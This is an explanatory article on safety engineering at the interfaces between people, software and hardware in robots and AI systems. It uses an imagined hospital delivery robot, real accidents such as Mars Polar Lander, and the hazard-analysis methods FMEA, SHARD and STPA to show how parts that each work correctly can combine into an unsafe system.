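# Safety at the interfaces between people, machines and software in AI and robotic systems

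## Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

Robots and other AI systems are built from many parts that have to work together. A hospital delivery robot combines cameras and motors from several manufacturers with software from several teams, and it works among nurses and patients who have never read its manual. Safety engineering has put much of its effort into finding the parts that can break and making them break less often. This still prevents many accidents, but it does little to prevent those that happen when every part works as specified and one part misinterprets another's output or behavior.

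Safe parts can make an unsafe system because one part can misinterpret the input it receives from another at an interface. An interface is a point where information, force, energy or authority passes between two parts of a system, or between a part and a person. Examples include a plug and the button a nurse presses to send a robot on its way.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, a definition adapted from an international standard. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a pavement delivery robot that is going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. This state is a hazard even if the pavement is empty and nobody gets hurt. Thomas (2013), in lecture slides on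 the hazard-analysis method STPA, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the surroundings. This definition is useful to designers because they can control the robot's speed but not whether a child steps in front of it.

The National Academies call a system safe when its risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, is below the level society tolerates in that setting. Safety concerns harm from faults and unintended interactions, while security concerns harm from deliberate attack. Accidents and attacks can cause the same collision. For example, an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same error in a robot's perception (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From bits to atoms*).

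### Two correct parts, one collision

An imaginary hospital robot fetches medicines and linen for the wards. Its planner, the software that turns a goal into a sequence of actions, comes from one company and its drive unit from another. The planner is specified to output the desired speed in centimetres per second. The drive unit is specified to accept a speed in metres per second and never to exceed 2 metres per second, a limit its maker chose with warehouses in mind. Both products pass their makers' tests.

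In the corridor, the planner sends the number 50, meaning 50 centimetres per second, a slow walk. The drive unit interprets this as 50 metres per second and cuts it to the permitted maximum of 2. Neither company can find a fault in its own product, but the robot moves at four times the intended speed. If it brakes at a = 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance v²/2a is 2 metres instead of the 12.5 centimetres the planner allowed for, and it hits anyone in the way with sixteen times the energy.

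Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this a component interaction accident and distinguishes it from a component failure accident, in which some part does not meet its requirements. Reliability is the probability that a part behaves as specified over time and under given conditions, so a more reliable planner would send its misleading 50 more consistently. A second, identical drive unit would misread the number in the same way. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. On this view, a system can be safe even if it contains an unreliable AI model. The textbook chapter *Safety* advises engineers to treat every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and to build the surrounding system so that the model's mistakes do not cause accidents.

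NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter probe over a confusion of units. According to NASA (2009), the requirements specified metric units, but the contractor delivered software that used English ones, so one part breached its specification. Checking that part against its requirements would have found the error, whereas the same check finds nothing wrong with the hospital robot.

A closer real parallel is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Tests showed that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000), Casani, who chaired the review board, explained that the software accepted and retained any signal that lasted for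 two consecutive readings. When the touchdown logic switched on at 40 metres, the software would have cut the engines at once, and the lander would have struck the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. Casani called the evidence for this compelling, but no flight data confirm that it happened.

Leveson presents this loss as a case where the legs and the software both performed as specified, but the investigators' accounts are less clear-cut. Casani testified that the programmers had not properly implemented the code meant to ignore early signals. The *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* text that SpaceNews published attributes the loss to a missing requirement, saying that nobody had told the programmers to clear spurious signals before using the sensors. Both descriptions are defensible, because system engineers had required that the software not use the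 sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but that requirement never reached the document the programmers worked from. Whether the software "failed" depends on which document it is judged against. Either way, the knowledge that unfolding legs disturb the sensors did not reach the people who needed it. A full system test might still have exposed the problem, but technicians had wired the sensors incorrectly because of a design error, and the team did not repeat the test with the right wiring.

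Machine learning blurs the distinction further. It is hard to say whether a pedestrian detector meets its specification when nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies note that the training data effectively serve as the specification, which is always incomplete. Some accidents involving learned components will therefore not fit neatly into either of Leveson's categories.

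### Three boundaries

People give an AI system instructions and receive displays, alarms or silence in return. The authority to decide what happens next also passes between them. Mismatches at this boundary are mostly about what a signal means or who has that authority. For example, a nurse might press "pause" to let a bed pass and assume the robot will wait for another command, when its designers meant "wait ten seconds". Leveson calls this kind of error, in which a person misjudges what state the automation is in, mode confusion, and expects more of it as people move into supervising machines.

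Robot software receives measurements from sensors and sends commands to motors. The numbers they exchange are correct only if the software and hardware agree on each number's unit, its direction and the moment it refers to. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected cases from ten open-source projects built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used middleware, or software that carries messages between a robot's sensors, programs and motors. In one case, mismatched camera calibration made a flat floor appear sloped. In another, a steering controller treated a position command as a velocity command, and in a third, the software computed the robot's rate of turn with the wrong sign. Timing matters as much. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that acts on a camera image 200 milliseconds old has already moved 40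 centimetres since the image was taken.

Systems built by different teams exchange messages, requests and sometimes physical goods. Failures between them usually come from a wrong assumption about the system on the other side. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a laser scanner that publishes its data under the name "laser_scan" while the mapping program listens for "scan" and so receives nothing. In a real bug from their collection, a program processed incoming messages as if they used a different time format, compared two incompatible timestamps and crashed.

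These three boundaries existed before AI, and a single accident can involve all of them. Leveson describes how the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. The ship was not on its usual route, and the loading ramp at Zeebrugge had not been designed for that type of ship. At high spring tide the ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he had to assume they were shut. Water came in and spread across the car deck, which had no dividing walls. The people who designed the ship, ran the harbour and set the timetable had each made decisions that were reasonable given what they knew.

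Chen and colleagues found 364 interaction bugs among 1,402 closed robot bug reports, or 26%. They analysed a random third of these 364 bugs, 121 in all, and found 83 between software parts, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment. The 26% is rough because the researchers started with a keyword search and dropped reports they could not fully understand. The study also counts bugs rather than injuries, and has no category for people misunderstanding the robot. Still, some of these errors affect the robot's physical behaviour. In one incident the study cites, a user's cancel request crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it had hit an obstacle.

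### Four layers of a robot

Feng and colleagues divide a robot with learned intelligence into four layers, numbered from the physical machine upwards. These layers make it easier to say where an interface sits.

| Layer | What it contains | Interface to the layer above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Physical interaction | Sensors, motors, power supply, low-level signalling | Device drivers and low-level buses or signals |
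| 2. System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, message-carrying software such as ROS | Middleware messages, for example ROS 2 topics (named data channels) |
| 3. Algorithm and decision | Perception, planning, control, language and vision models | Networks, remote programming interfaces, update and telemetry channels |
| 4. Cloud–edge and data | Remote updates, training systems, shared datasets, fleet data | None |

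The fetching robot's unit error occurs between layers 2 and 3. The planner publishes a number, and the middleware delivers it intact. A data type check doesn't catch the error, because 50 is a valid number in either unit.

The survey presents this as one useful decomposition among several, with logical boundaries that need not match those of physical components. For interface safety, the main gap is that people have no layer. A nurse interacts with the robot at layer 1 when it brushes past her and at layer 3 when she speaks to it, but the table's right-hand column includes neither interaction. Separately built systems are also hard to place, since another company's product can enter at any layer.

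### Three traditions of safety work

Each of these layers has attracted its own safety specialists. Feng and colleagues trace three traditions, which arose with successive kinds of robot.

Functional safety came with industrial robots. It reduces harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults through hazard analysis, redundancy and graded targets for how dependable a protective function must be. It is less suited to preventing injuries from a machine that is working correctly, such as a crushed hand. Physical safety began to address that problem when robots started sharing space with workers. Its practitioners measure how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take and design robots to stay below those limits. A robot that stays within them can still deliver the wrong drug to a patient. Behavioural safety, the youngest and least codified tradition, deals with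 bad decisions by a machine that perceives only part of an open world. Autonomous vehicles prompted it, and robots that run on large language models have made it more pressing. A robot that makes good decisions can still cause harm if a brake fails, and screening a model's text for harmful language does not establish that the resulting movement is safe.

The survey argues that the safety traditions add to one another, so a robot driven by a language model still needs mechanical interlocks and soft contact. Some of its classifications are loose. For example, it places STPA under functional safety, although Leveson's main argument is that looking for failures is not enough.

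Having all three does not guarantee that someone checks the interfaces between the parts. Functional safety covers design faults in software, so in principle it includes the unit error, but each company would search its own product and find no fault. A specialist in contact forces might set the bumper's limits for a robot that moves at half a metre per second. Someone reviewing the planner's behaviour would see a sensible decision to drive slowly.

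### What physical action changes

Software without motors can also do harm, as when a medical program suggests an unsafe radiation dose and a physician follows it, but the physician at least has a chance to catch the error before it reaches the patient. Feng and colleagues observe that the same perception model can be benign in a purely digital setting and hazardous once it drives motors. Physical effects are also typically irreversible. A robot that has knocked a patient over cannot undo the fall the way an office program can undo an edit. For this reason the survey treats recoverability, the capacity to detect, isolate and compensate for a fault during operation, as a property separate from robustness.

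The other difference is the closed loop. A robot acts, measures the result and acts again, so a wrong measurement feeds the next action. Suppose an engineer finds the fetching robot's unit error and converts the commands, but forgets the speed reports that come back from the drive unit. These still arrive in metres per second, and the planner still reads them as centimetres. Ten times a second the planner adds to its command one fifth of the shortfall it perceives. With true speed v and a target of 0.5 metres per second, correct readings give

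v_next = v + 0.2 × (0.5 − v),

which settles at 0.5. With readings a hundred times too small, the rule becomes

v_next = v + 0.2 × (0.5 − v/100),

which would settle only at 50 metres per second. For the first two steps the cases are almost identical: 0.10 and then 0.18 metres per second with correct readings, 0.10 and then 0.20 with wrong ones. After about half a second the faulty robot passes its target, and after about two seconds it reaches the drive unit's limit of 2, having covered roughly two metres of corridor. All that time the planner's own record shows a robot that is barely moving. The feedback that should have corrected the error has fed it, faster than most bystanders could react.

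### How many links there can be

Each part in a system of n parts can pair with n − 1 others, so the system has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, counting each pair once. Doubling the number of parts from 12 to 24 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 66 to 276.

Real designs have far fewer links, largely because engineers deliberately keep parts separate. If the twelve parts are arranged in four layers of three, with every part linked to the others in its layer and a single controlled interface between neighbouring layers, there are 12 links within the layers and 3 between them, 15 in all.

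Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, credit air traffic control's safety record to this kind of separation. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and flight phases that do not interact, and they strictly limited the handoffs between them. Controllers also keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The paper is partly a reply to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly reaches many others. Dulac and colleagues agree that these properties make systems prone to accidents but think Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds parts and therefore links. At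 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Decoupling the parts or removing unneeded ones lowers the risk without adding links, though it often makes the system less efficient.

The 15 links also include only those that somebody designed. Two parts with no cable between them may draw on the same battery, and a motor can warm the camera bolted next to it until its calibration drifts.

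## Listing the interfaces and what each side assumes

The first task is to draw the whole system and list every interface before analysing any. An engineer who starts with the analysis will mostly study the interfaces already in mind, and can miss those that nobody designed. For example, a motor can warm the camera beside it, but no wiring diagram shows that connection.

This section again uses the imaginary fetching robot as its example, with invented numbers. The robot has a wheeled base and one arm, and it collects its loads from the hospital's stores. Nurses ask it for things in ordinary language. It rides a lift and shares corridors with another maker's cleaning robot. It reports to a fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs to delivery robots. When it is stuck, it can call a remote helper, a person who sees through its cameras and gives advice while the robot keeps control of its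 wheels. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a real wheeled robot with an arm that carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital.

### Three ways to draw it

A layered architecture, like the four layers of Feng and colleagues, sorts parts by their distance from the hardware. It is good for tracing data, such as a camera image going up to the planner or a software update coming down from the cloud. Feng and colleagues note that the simpler perception–planning–control diagram omits the cloud. The four layers include the cloud but still omit the nurse.

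A control structure is a diagram showing who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the conventions. Controllers go above whatever they control, with commands running down, feedback running up, and other information running sideways. Vertical position shows authority, not wiring. Labels should name what is sent ("open doors"), not the medium ("network"). A command arrow means only that there is a way to send the command, which may still get lost or which the receiver may ignore.

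In table form, the fetching robot's control structure looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Receiver | Feedback to the controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | Fetch, pause, cancel | Planner | Read-back of the request, arrival message |
| Fleet manager | Next job, hold, clear the area | Planner | Position, battery level, job status |
| Remote helper | Advice on a route or an object | Planner | Camera images, intended path |
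| Planner | Speed and turn, arm movements | Drive unit, arm | Wheel speed, joint positions, grip force |
| Fleet manager | Go to floor, open doors | Lift controller | Floor, door state, mode |
| Facilities staff | Key switch to passenger use | Lift controller | None |
| Cleaning robot's own software | Cleaning route | Cleaning robot | Position, water level |

According to the *STPA Handbook*, drawing the structure is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, and here it exposes several. The nurse, the fleet manager and the remote helper can all command the planner. If a nurse presses "pause" while the fleet manager orders the robot out of the way, there is no rule for which command takes priority. No controller has authority over both robots when they meet in a narrow corridor. The facilities worker who turns the lift's key gets no feedback about whether a robot is inside.

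An activity diagram gives each actor a lane and puts the steps in time order. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) count every arrow between a human lane and a machine lane as an interaction. Each of these arrows ends at the receiver's act of observing, so the analyst has to ask whether the receiver is looking at that moment. The paper demonstrates the method on an invented air traffic control system, so the method's value on a real project is less certain.

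Lanes also help identify people who don't command anything and could easily be missed in a drawing of only the chain of command. Valner and colleagues list thirteen steps for one delivery in Tartu, three of which need a person to press a button on the robot's screen. The laboratory staff also had to leave the laboratory to collect the samples.

All three drawings show physical effects poorly, and the *STPA Handbook* says that a control structure does not usually capture things like proximity. The cleaning robot and the fetching robot exchange no messages, but the cleaning robot leaves water on the floor where the fetching robot has to brake. If the water halves the fetching robot's deceleration from 1 to 0.5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 0.5 metres per second doubles from 12.5 to 25 centimetres. The surest way to find such links is to walk the route with a floor plan.

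### What to write down for each interface

Each interface on the list gets a record with eight entries.

The content entry has to specify values exactly, down to how a floor's name is written. The Robotics Middleware Framework (RMF) is open-source software that coordinates mixed robot fleets with a building's lifts and doors. In a post on an RMF forum, *RMF does not send a command to board the lift*, MrOCW (2024) described a robot that would not board a lift standing open at the right floor. The request had named the floor "L03" and the lift reported "L3". The entry for a status message also needs to note what the message is evidence for. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) describes how the operators' display at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 reported that the system had sent a valve the command to close, when the valve was still open.

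Each side also assumes units and a coordinate frame. Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* sets common rules for ROS because inconsistency often causes integration problems, but it allows exceptions, and hardware makers have their own conventions. bebop-autonomy's *Coordinate System Conventions*, which documents driver software for a small drone, lists four sets of axes for that drone. Positive y means left in the ROS messages, right in the drone's attitude data and south in its velocity data. In Tartu, the robot navigated by a map it had made, while the fleet software used the hospital's floor plan, so the team had to align the two.

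The update rate and the maximum data age are separate entries, because a program can send the same stale reading ten times a second. Documentation can also give conflicting rates. *Lift and Doors Integration*, the documentation for a library whose robots ride a service lift, gives the rate of the lift's status messages as once a second in one place and every two seconds in another.

Authority means who may command and who may overrule. OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)*, part of the RMF manual, describes an adapter program that screens lift requests, passes on only the appropriate ones and cancels any that bypass it.

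The last two entries are what silence means and what happens on failure. In *Securing the Interface*, Ladkin (2010) proposes testing them by checking that each participant has an explicit procedure for every reachable combination of the relevant conditions. He reports that Bernd Sieker formally analysed the spoken rules that German administrative law set for dispatching trains on lightly used single-track lines, and found intermediate states with no explicit next step.

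Here is the record for one interface at each of the three boundaries:

| Entry | Nurse to planner: a request | Planner to drive unit: a movement command | Lift to fleet manager: lift status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Item, amount, destination | Forward speed, rate of turn | Floor, doors, motion, mode, which robot has the lift |
| Units | Packs as the stores count them | Metres per second, radians per second | Floor names from one shared list |
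| Coordinate frame | Ward and room names on the hospital plan | Robot's base; forward and anticlockwise are positive | Hospital plan, aligned with the robot's map |
| Update rate | Once per request | 20 times a second | Every 2 seconds |
| Greatest data age | 15 minutes, then ask again | 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Authority | Nurse requests and cancels; only a pharmacist releases controlled drugs | Planner; bumper and emergency stop overrule it | Lift controller; fire alarm and staff key overrule robots |
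| Silence means | Not confirmed, so do not set off | Stop | Lift state unknown, so do not enter |
| On failure | Stay put and display the stores' phone number | Brake at 1 metre per second squared, alert fleet manager | Lift returns to passenger use; robot inside: not agreed |

Filling in the numbers is itself a check on the assumptions. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot travels 5 centimetres in the 0.1 seconds it takes a command to arrive, so it needs 17.5 centimetres to stop instead of 12.5. Lift data that is 5 seconds old is good enough for deciding whether to queue. But the robot covers 2.5 metres in that time, which could take it into closing doors, so it must also check the doorway with its own sensors.

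### Contracts, and a robot left in a lift

An interface contract adds a conditional guarantee to the record. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it as a pair C = (A, G), where A is the assumption about a component's inputs and G is the guarantee about its outputs whenever A holds. The component fulfils the contract if A ⇒ G. When A is false, this implication is true whatever the component does. The drive unit that misread the planner's speed therefore did not break its contract, because its assumption about units was false.

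So somebody has to check the assumptions. The rule is that each one must follow from another part's guarantee or from a stated condition of use. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) gives a formal version, which for parts 1 to n comes to

A_system ∧ G_1 ∧ … ∧ G_n ⇒ A_i for every part i.

The parts' guarantees must also together imply whatever the system as a whole promises. A_system is where the conditions of use go.

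The robot's contract assumes that once the robot has entered the lift, the lift will carry it to the requested floor and hold the doors open until it has left. The lift's contract, modelled on the library's, guarantees that the lift will follow the fleet manager's commands and hold its doors while the link works, and that it will return to passenger use if the link fails. The lift's guarantee therefore covers the robot's assumption only while the link works, and no condition of use covers a link failure.

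Suppose the link fails while the robot is riding from floor 2 to floor 4. A visitor on floor 3 presses the call button, the lift stops there, and the doors open. The planner is set for floor 4, so the robot drives out and starts to navigate floor 3 with the floor 4 map. Both products have behaved as their contracts specify. The library's own documentation, *Lift and Doors Integration*, has the same gap. It lists eight exceptions, including a lost link and a fire alarm that sends the lift to the first floor, but none of them distinguishes an empty car from one with a robot in it.

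Any of three parties could close the gap. The lift maker could promise to finish the robot's trip before taking passengers. The robot maker could assume less by having the robot read a floor marker before it leaves the car. Or the hospital could require, as a condition of use, that a trained porter with a lift key is always within two minutes' reach. The lift maker's option depends on knowing whether a robot is aboard, which can be hard. *Preventing rotation in lift and use docking to enter and exit*, another RMF forum thread, concerns a robot that might fail to enter a lift properly. The user understood the software to send the lift on if the robot's reported position was inside and to release it otherwise, but neither action suits a robot stuck across the threshold.

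Contracts are harder to apply when the two sides run at different speeds. For example, a planner may choose a route once a second while the drive controller corrects the wheels a hundred times in between. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) treats this as the main difficulty in joining control layers, because a guarantee stated in one layer's timing has to be translated into the other's before it can satisfy an assumption there.

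### Where the conditions of use run out

The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, quote the industry definition, which includes geography, time of day and road features. The fetching robot's domain might be floors 1 to 4 of one building, with dry, level floors, the lights on, loads under 10 kilograms and trained staff on duty. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside this domain, and that detecting when a system has left it is not simple.

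A robot may have no sensor for a condition, such as a wet floor. Conditions also interact. With braking deceleration a and clear distance d, the highest speed from which the robot can stop in time is √(2ad), so the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the other two quantities. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that most work treats the operating domain as a region in a space with one axis per condition, and that the flat-sided shapes some of it uses cannot represent nonlinear limits. A flat-sided approximation to this curve will forbid some safe combinations or allow some unsafe ones.

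Machine learning makes the edge of the domain even harder to find, because a learned model has its own limits. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have had too few examples in training to recognise it. Similarly, a hospital robot could fail to detect a person in an unusually wide wheelchair even when every written condition holds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain.

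A remote operator can also deliberately guide a robot outside its domain. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the car's own emergency manoeuvre may not work because the car is outside the conditions its designers planned for. Brettin and colleagues propose limiting remote operation to places where the vehicle can still bring itself to a low-risk stop. Under this limit, a remote operator could guide the fetching robot through a ward under renovation only if the robot could stop safely there on its own.

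Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning near the edge of the domain, or a safety margin around the expected conditions. They admit that the edge may be hard to detect and that how to validate such domains is an open research question.

### Who and what the list leaves out

Engineers leave some assumptions unstated more often than others. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on software-controlled machines. Sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5% of the labels assigned to these assumptions, and human behaviour was among the rarest subjects. The study excluded research on human interaction with such machines, which partly explains why so few assumptions concerned human behaviour but does less to explain why so few concerned sensing.

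Maintenance and support staff are easy to forget because they deal with the robot when it is not doing its job. The sign that they have been left out is work the robot needs but nobody is assigned, such as cleaning it or recovering it after a fault. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) added this work to the schedules of simulated hospital porters. Two robots needed 56.4 minutes of support per 100 beds a day, and slightly more requests ended up late or incomplete than with porters alone. The durations and staffing are assumptions, so the exact figure matters less than the finding that the robots take up some staff time.

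If everyone on the drawing has a login or has been trained, the drawing leaves out bystanders. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* found 23 accidents with mobile robots in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, which mainly caused leg and foot fractures. Employers file these reports about workers, so the reports are a poor guide to the risk for bystanders such as patients and visitors.

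Unplugging the building's internet connection can reveal a cloud service missing from the list of interfaces, because a supposedly local function stops. In the library, messages between the fleet software and the lift pass through a commercial cloud service, and the list of exceptions has no entry for losing it. The University of Waterloo's *System created for autonomous robot helpers in busy hospitals* (2026) describes a system that also steers robots through the cloud, using sensors on the ceiling.

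A change of software version that nobody on the drawing could have made suggests that the drawing omits an update channel. Ladkin retells a second-hand story about a technical meeting where a humanoid robot in the corner suddenly began to move rapidly. A researcher elsewhere was loading new software into the robot and did not realise that it was running the software immediately.

Informal workarounds leave traces, such as a wedged door, a borrowed key card, or supplies that reach the ward without a matching robot trip in the logs. In Tartu, the engineers built a workaround of their own, a small motor that swiped a key card to open a door. Valner and colleagues report that the door devices ran out of power and that the card was exposed. Staff may also stop using the robot. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of hospital robots, cites a study in which unreliable robots led employees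 to do the tasks themselves and refuse to use the machines again. The robot's log would then show fewer failures because the robot would be making fewer trips.

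## Finding what can go wrong at each interface

An interface record states what each side expects of the other. Hazard analysis is the search for ways those expectations could be wrong and someone could be hurt as a result. Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues point out in *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction* that IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard for electrical and programmable control systems, does not prescribe a technique for this search. Engineers therefore have to choose one.

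The interface that carries movement commands from the fetching robot's planner to its drive unit is a useful test. Suppose it has three unnoticed problems. The planner still sends speeds in centimetres per second, but the drive unit expects metres per second. The brake lining wears out sooner than its maker promised. The drive unit halts the robot whenever the link to the planner drops, so the robot could stop in a lift doorway during a fire.

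### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps. The analyst divides the system into components, writes down what each one is for, lists the ways it could fail with their causes and effects, scores each failure, and chooses countermeasures. The score is the risk priority number,

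RPN = S × O × D,

where S is the severity of the effect, O is how often the failure occurs and D is how hard it is to detect. With each factor on a scale from 1 to 5, the product lies between 1 and 125. For the movement command, an analyst might write:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | Worn lining halves the deceleration | Robot needs twice the braking distance and may hit someone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
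| Wheel-speed sensor | Reads too low | Drive unit speeds up to compensate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Planner's computer | Freezes and repeats its last command | Robot keeps driving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Link cable | Breaks | Robot halts | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The brake correctly gets the highest score. The analysis misses the unit mismatch because neither product fails. The broken cable gets the lowest score because the analyst assumed that halting is harmless, which is usually true in a corridor. A more alert analyst could have avoided both mistakes. Sulaman and colleagues include interface errors among the causes they look for, and an analyst who treated the message as a separate part could add a row for "wrong value", but a list of parts wouldn't prompt them to do so.

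### Guide words

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each intended function of a design and applies a fixed list of words to it, such as "more", "less" and "reverse". Each word suggests a way the function could deviate from what the designers intended. The method dates from the 1960s, and a team typically has five or six analysts and a leader. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used a variant for computer systems called SHARD, which has five guide words and concentrates on the information that passes between parts. Here are its words applied to the movement command:

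| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | No command arrives | Broken cable, crashed planner | Robot halts, perhaps in a lift doorway |
| Commission | A command arrives that no job called for | Test program left running | Robot drives off while a nurse is unloading it |
| Early | Command arrives before the arm has folded | Planner does not wait for the arm's position report | Arm sweeps along the corridor |
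| Late | Command to stop arrives half a second late | Congested network | Robot travels another 25 centimetres before it brakes |
| Value | Speed is too high | Unit mismatch | Robot drives at 2 metres per second |

A guide word gives the team a deviation, but the team has to work out the cause. With "value", they will find the unit mismatch only if one of them knows both products or thinks to compare the two manuals. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* lists reliance on expert judgement as a weakness of HAZOP-UML, in which analysts apply guide words to software diagrams. It also warns that the method generates a large number of deviations. The worn brake doesn't appear in the table above because the command itself is correct.

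Stefanakos and colleagues applied SHARD to MammoBot, a two-armed research robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays, when staff can't hold them because of the radiation. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers went through an eight-stage diagram of the procedure and applied SHARD's five guide words to each action. For pure decisions they dropped "early" and "late", since a premature decision shows up as a wrong or missing one. Technical and configuration problems dominated the start of the procedure, and timing and sequence problems became more common later.

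The original design required the robot to respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. If this were the only requirement, a robot could meet it by moving before the patient was ready. The revised requirement lets the robot carry out a command only when the patient is ready, the posture is valid and start-up is complete. The one-second limit applies after those checks.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the losses that the people involved want to prevent. *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which covers a form of radiotherapy, lists four, from harm to the patient to damage to the department's reputation. For the fetching robot, two are enough: someone is injured (L1), or a patient goes without an urgent medicine (L2).

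The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to these losses. In one, the robot is moving while a person is within its stopping distance (H1, which can lead to L1). In another, the robot blocks a doorway or corridor that people need in an emergency (H2, which can lead to both losses).

The next step is the control structure, which already exists for this robot. The analyst takes each command in it and looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in some particular situation. There are four ways for this to happen:

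| Type | "Drive forward", from planner to drive unit | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | Planner sends no command while the robot is halfway out of a lift during a fire alarm | H2 |
| Wrongly given | Planner commands 0.5 metres per second with a person 15 centimetres ahead | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | Planner commands movement before the nurse has taken her hand out of the tray | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Planner keeps commanding forward movement after the robot has reached the bed | H1 |

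Each entry includes the situation, so the silent link now counts as a hazard. The FMEA table listed only one effect for halting, wherever the robot was.

The last step is to develop causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the planner may command the robot to drive at a person 15 centimetres away because it is using an old camera image. It may also treat the floor as dry because no sensor reports water, or give priority to an order from the fleet manager to clear the area. The analyst also looks for cases where the planner sends a safe command but the drive unit carries out a different one, such as the unit mismatch.

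Each scenario should produce a constraint that engineers can test. With speed v, delay t and braking deceleration a, the planner must not command forward movement unless the clear distance d satisfies

d > vt + v²/2a.

At 0.5 metres per second, a wet floor raises this minimum from 17.5 to 30 centimetres, so the robot needs either a way to detect water or a permanent 30-centimetre margin.

A safeguard is also a controller and can act unsafely. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which covers software with learned components, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. The analyst therefore adds each new safeguard to the control structure and repeats the analysis. If the hospital adds a filter that blocks forward commands near people, it needs to know what the filter does when a crowd surrounds a robot in a doorway.

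STPA can also treat people as controllers. The MammoBot team applied it only to the actions of radiographers and patients, because SHARD had already covered the technical faults. For example, a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable, or a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* takes a similar approach to a robot that helps people put on clothes. There are too many possible human actions to list in the abstract, so the analysis goes through one scenario of the task segment by segment.

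### When a person has to interpret the machine

Larwood and colleagues focus on how a person makes sense of what a machine displays, which the unsafe actions above cover only a little. They build on work by LaMonica and colleagues that describes the human and the machine as each repeating a loop: observe the situation, orient (work out what it means), decide, and act. The two loops may run at very different speeds, and they connect wherever one side passes information to the other.

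The method has five steps. The first two, drawing the activity diagram and marking each interaction between a human and a machine, are the same as for listing interfaces. The analyst then applies a general list of failure modes to each interaction, rewords the failures that fit so that they describe the specific application, and traces each one back to its causes and forward to its effects on the whole system. The paper gives no fixed procedure for this last step.

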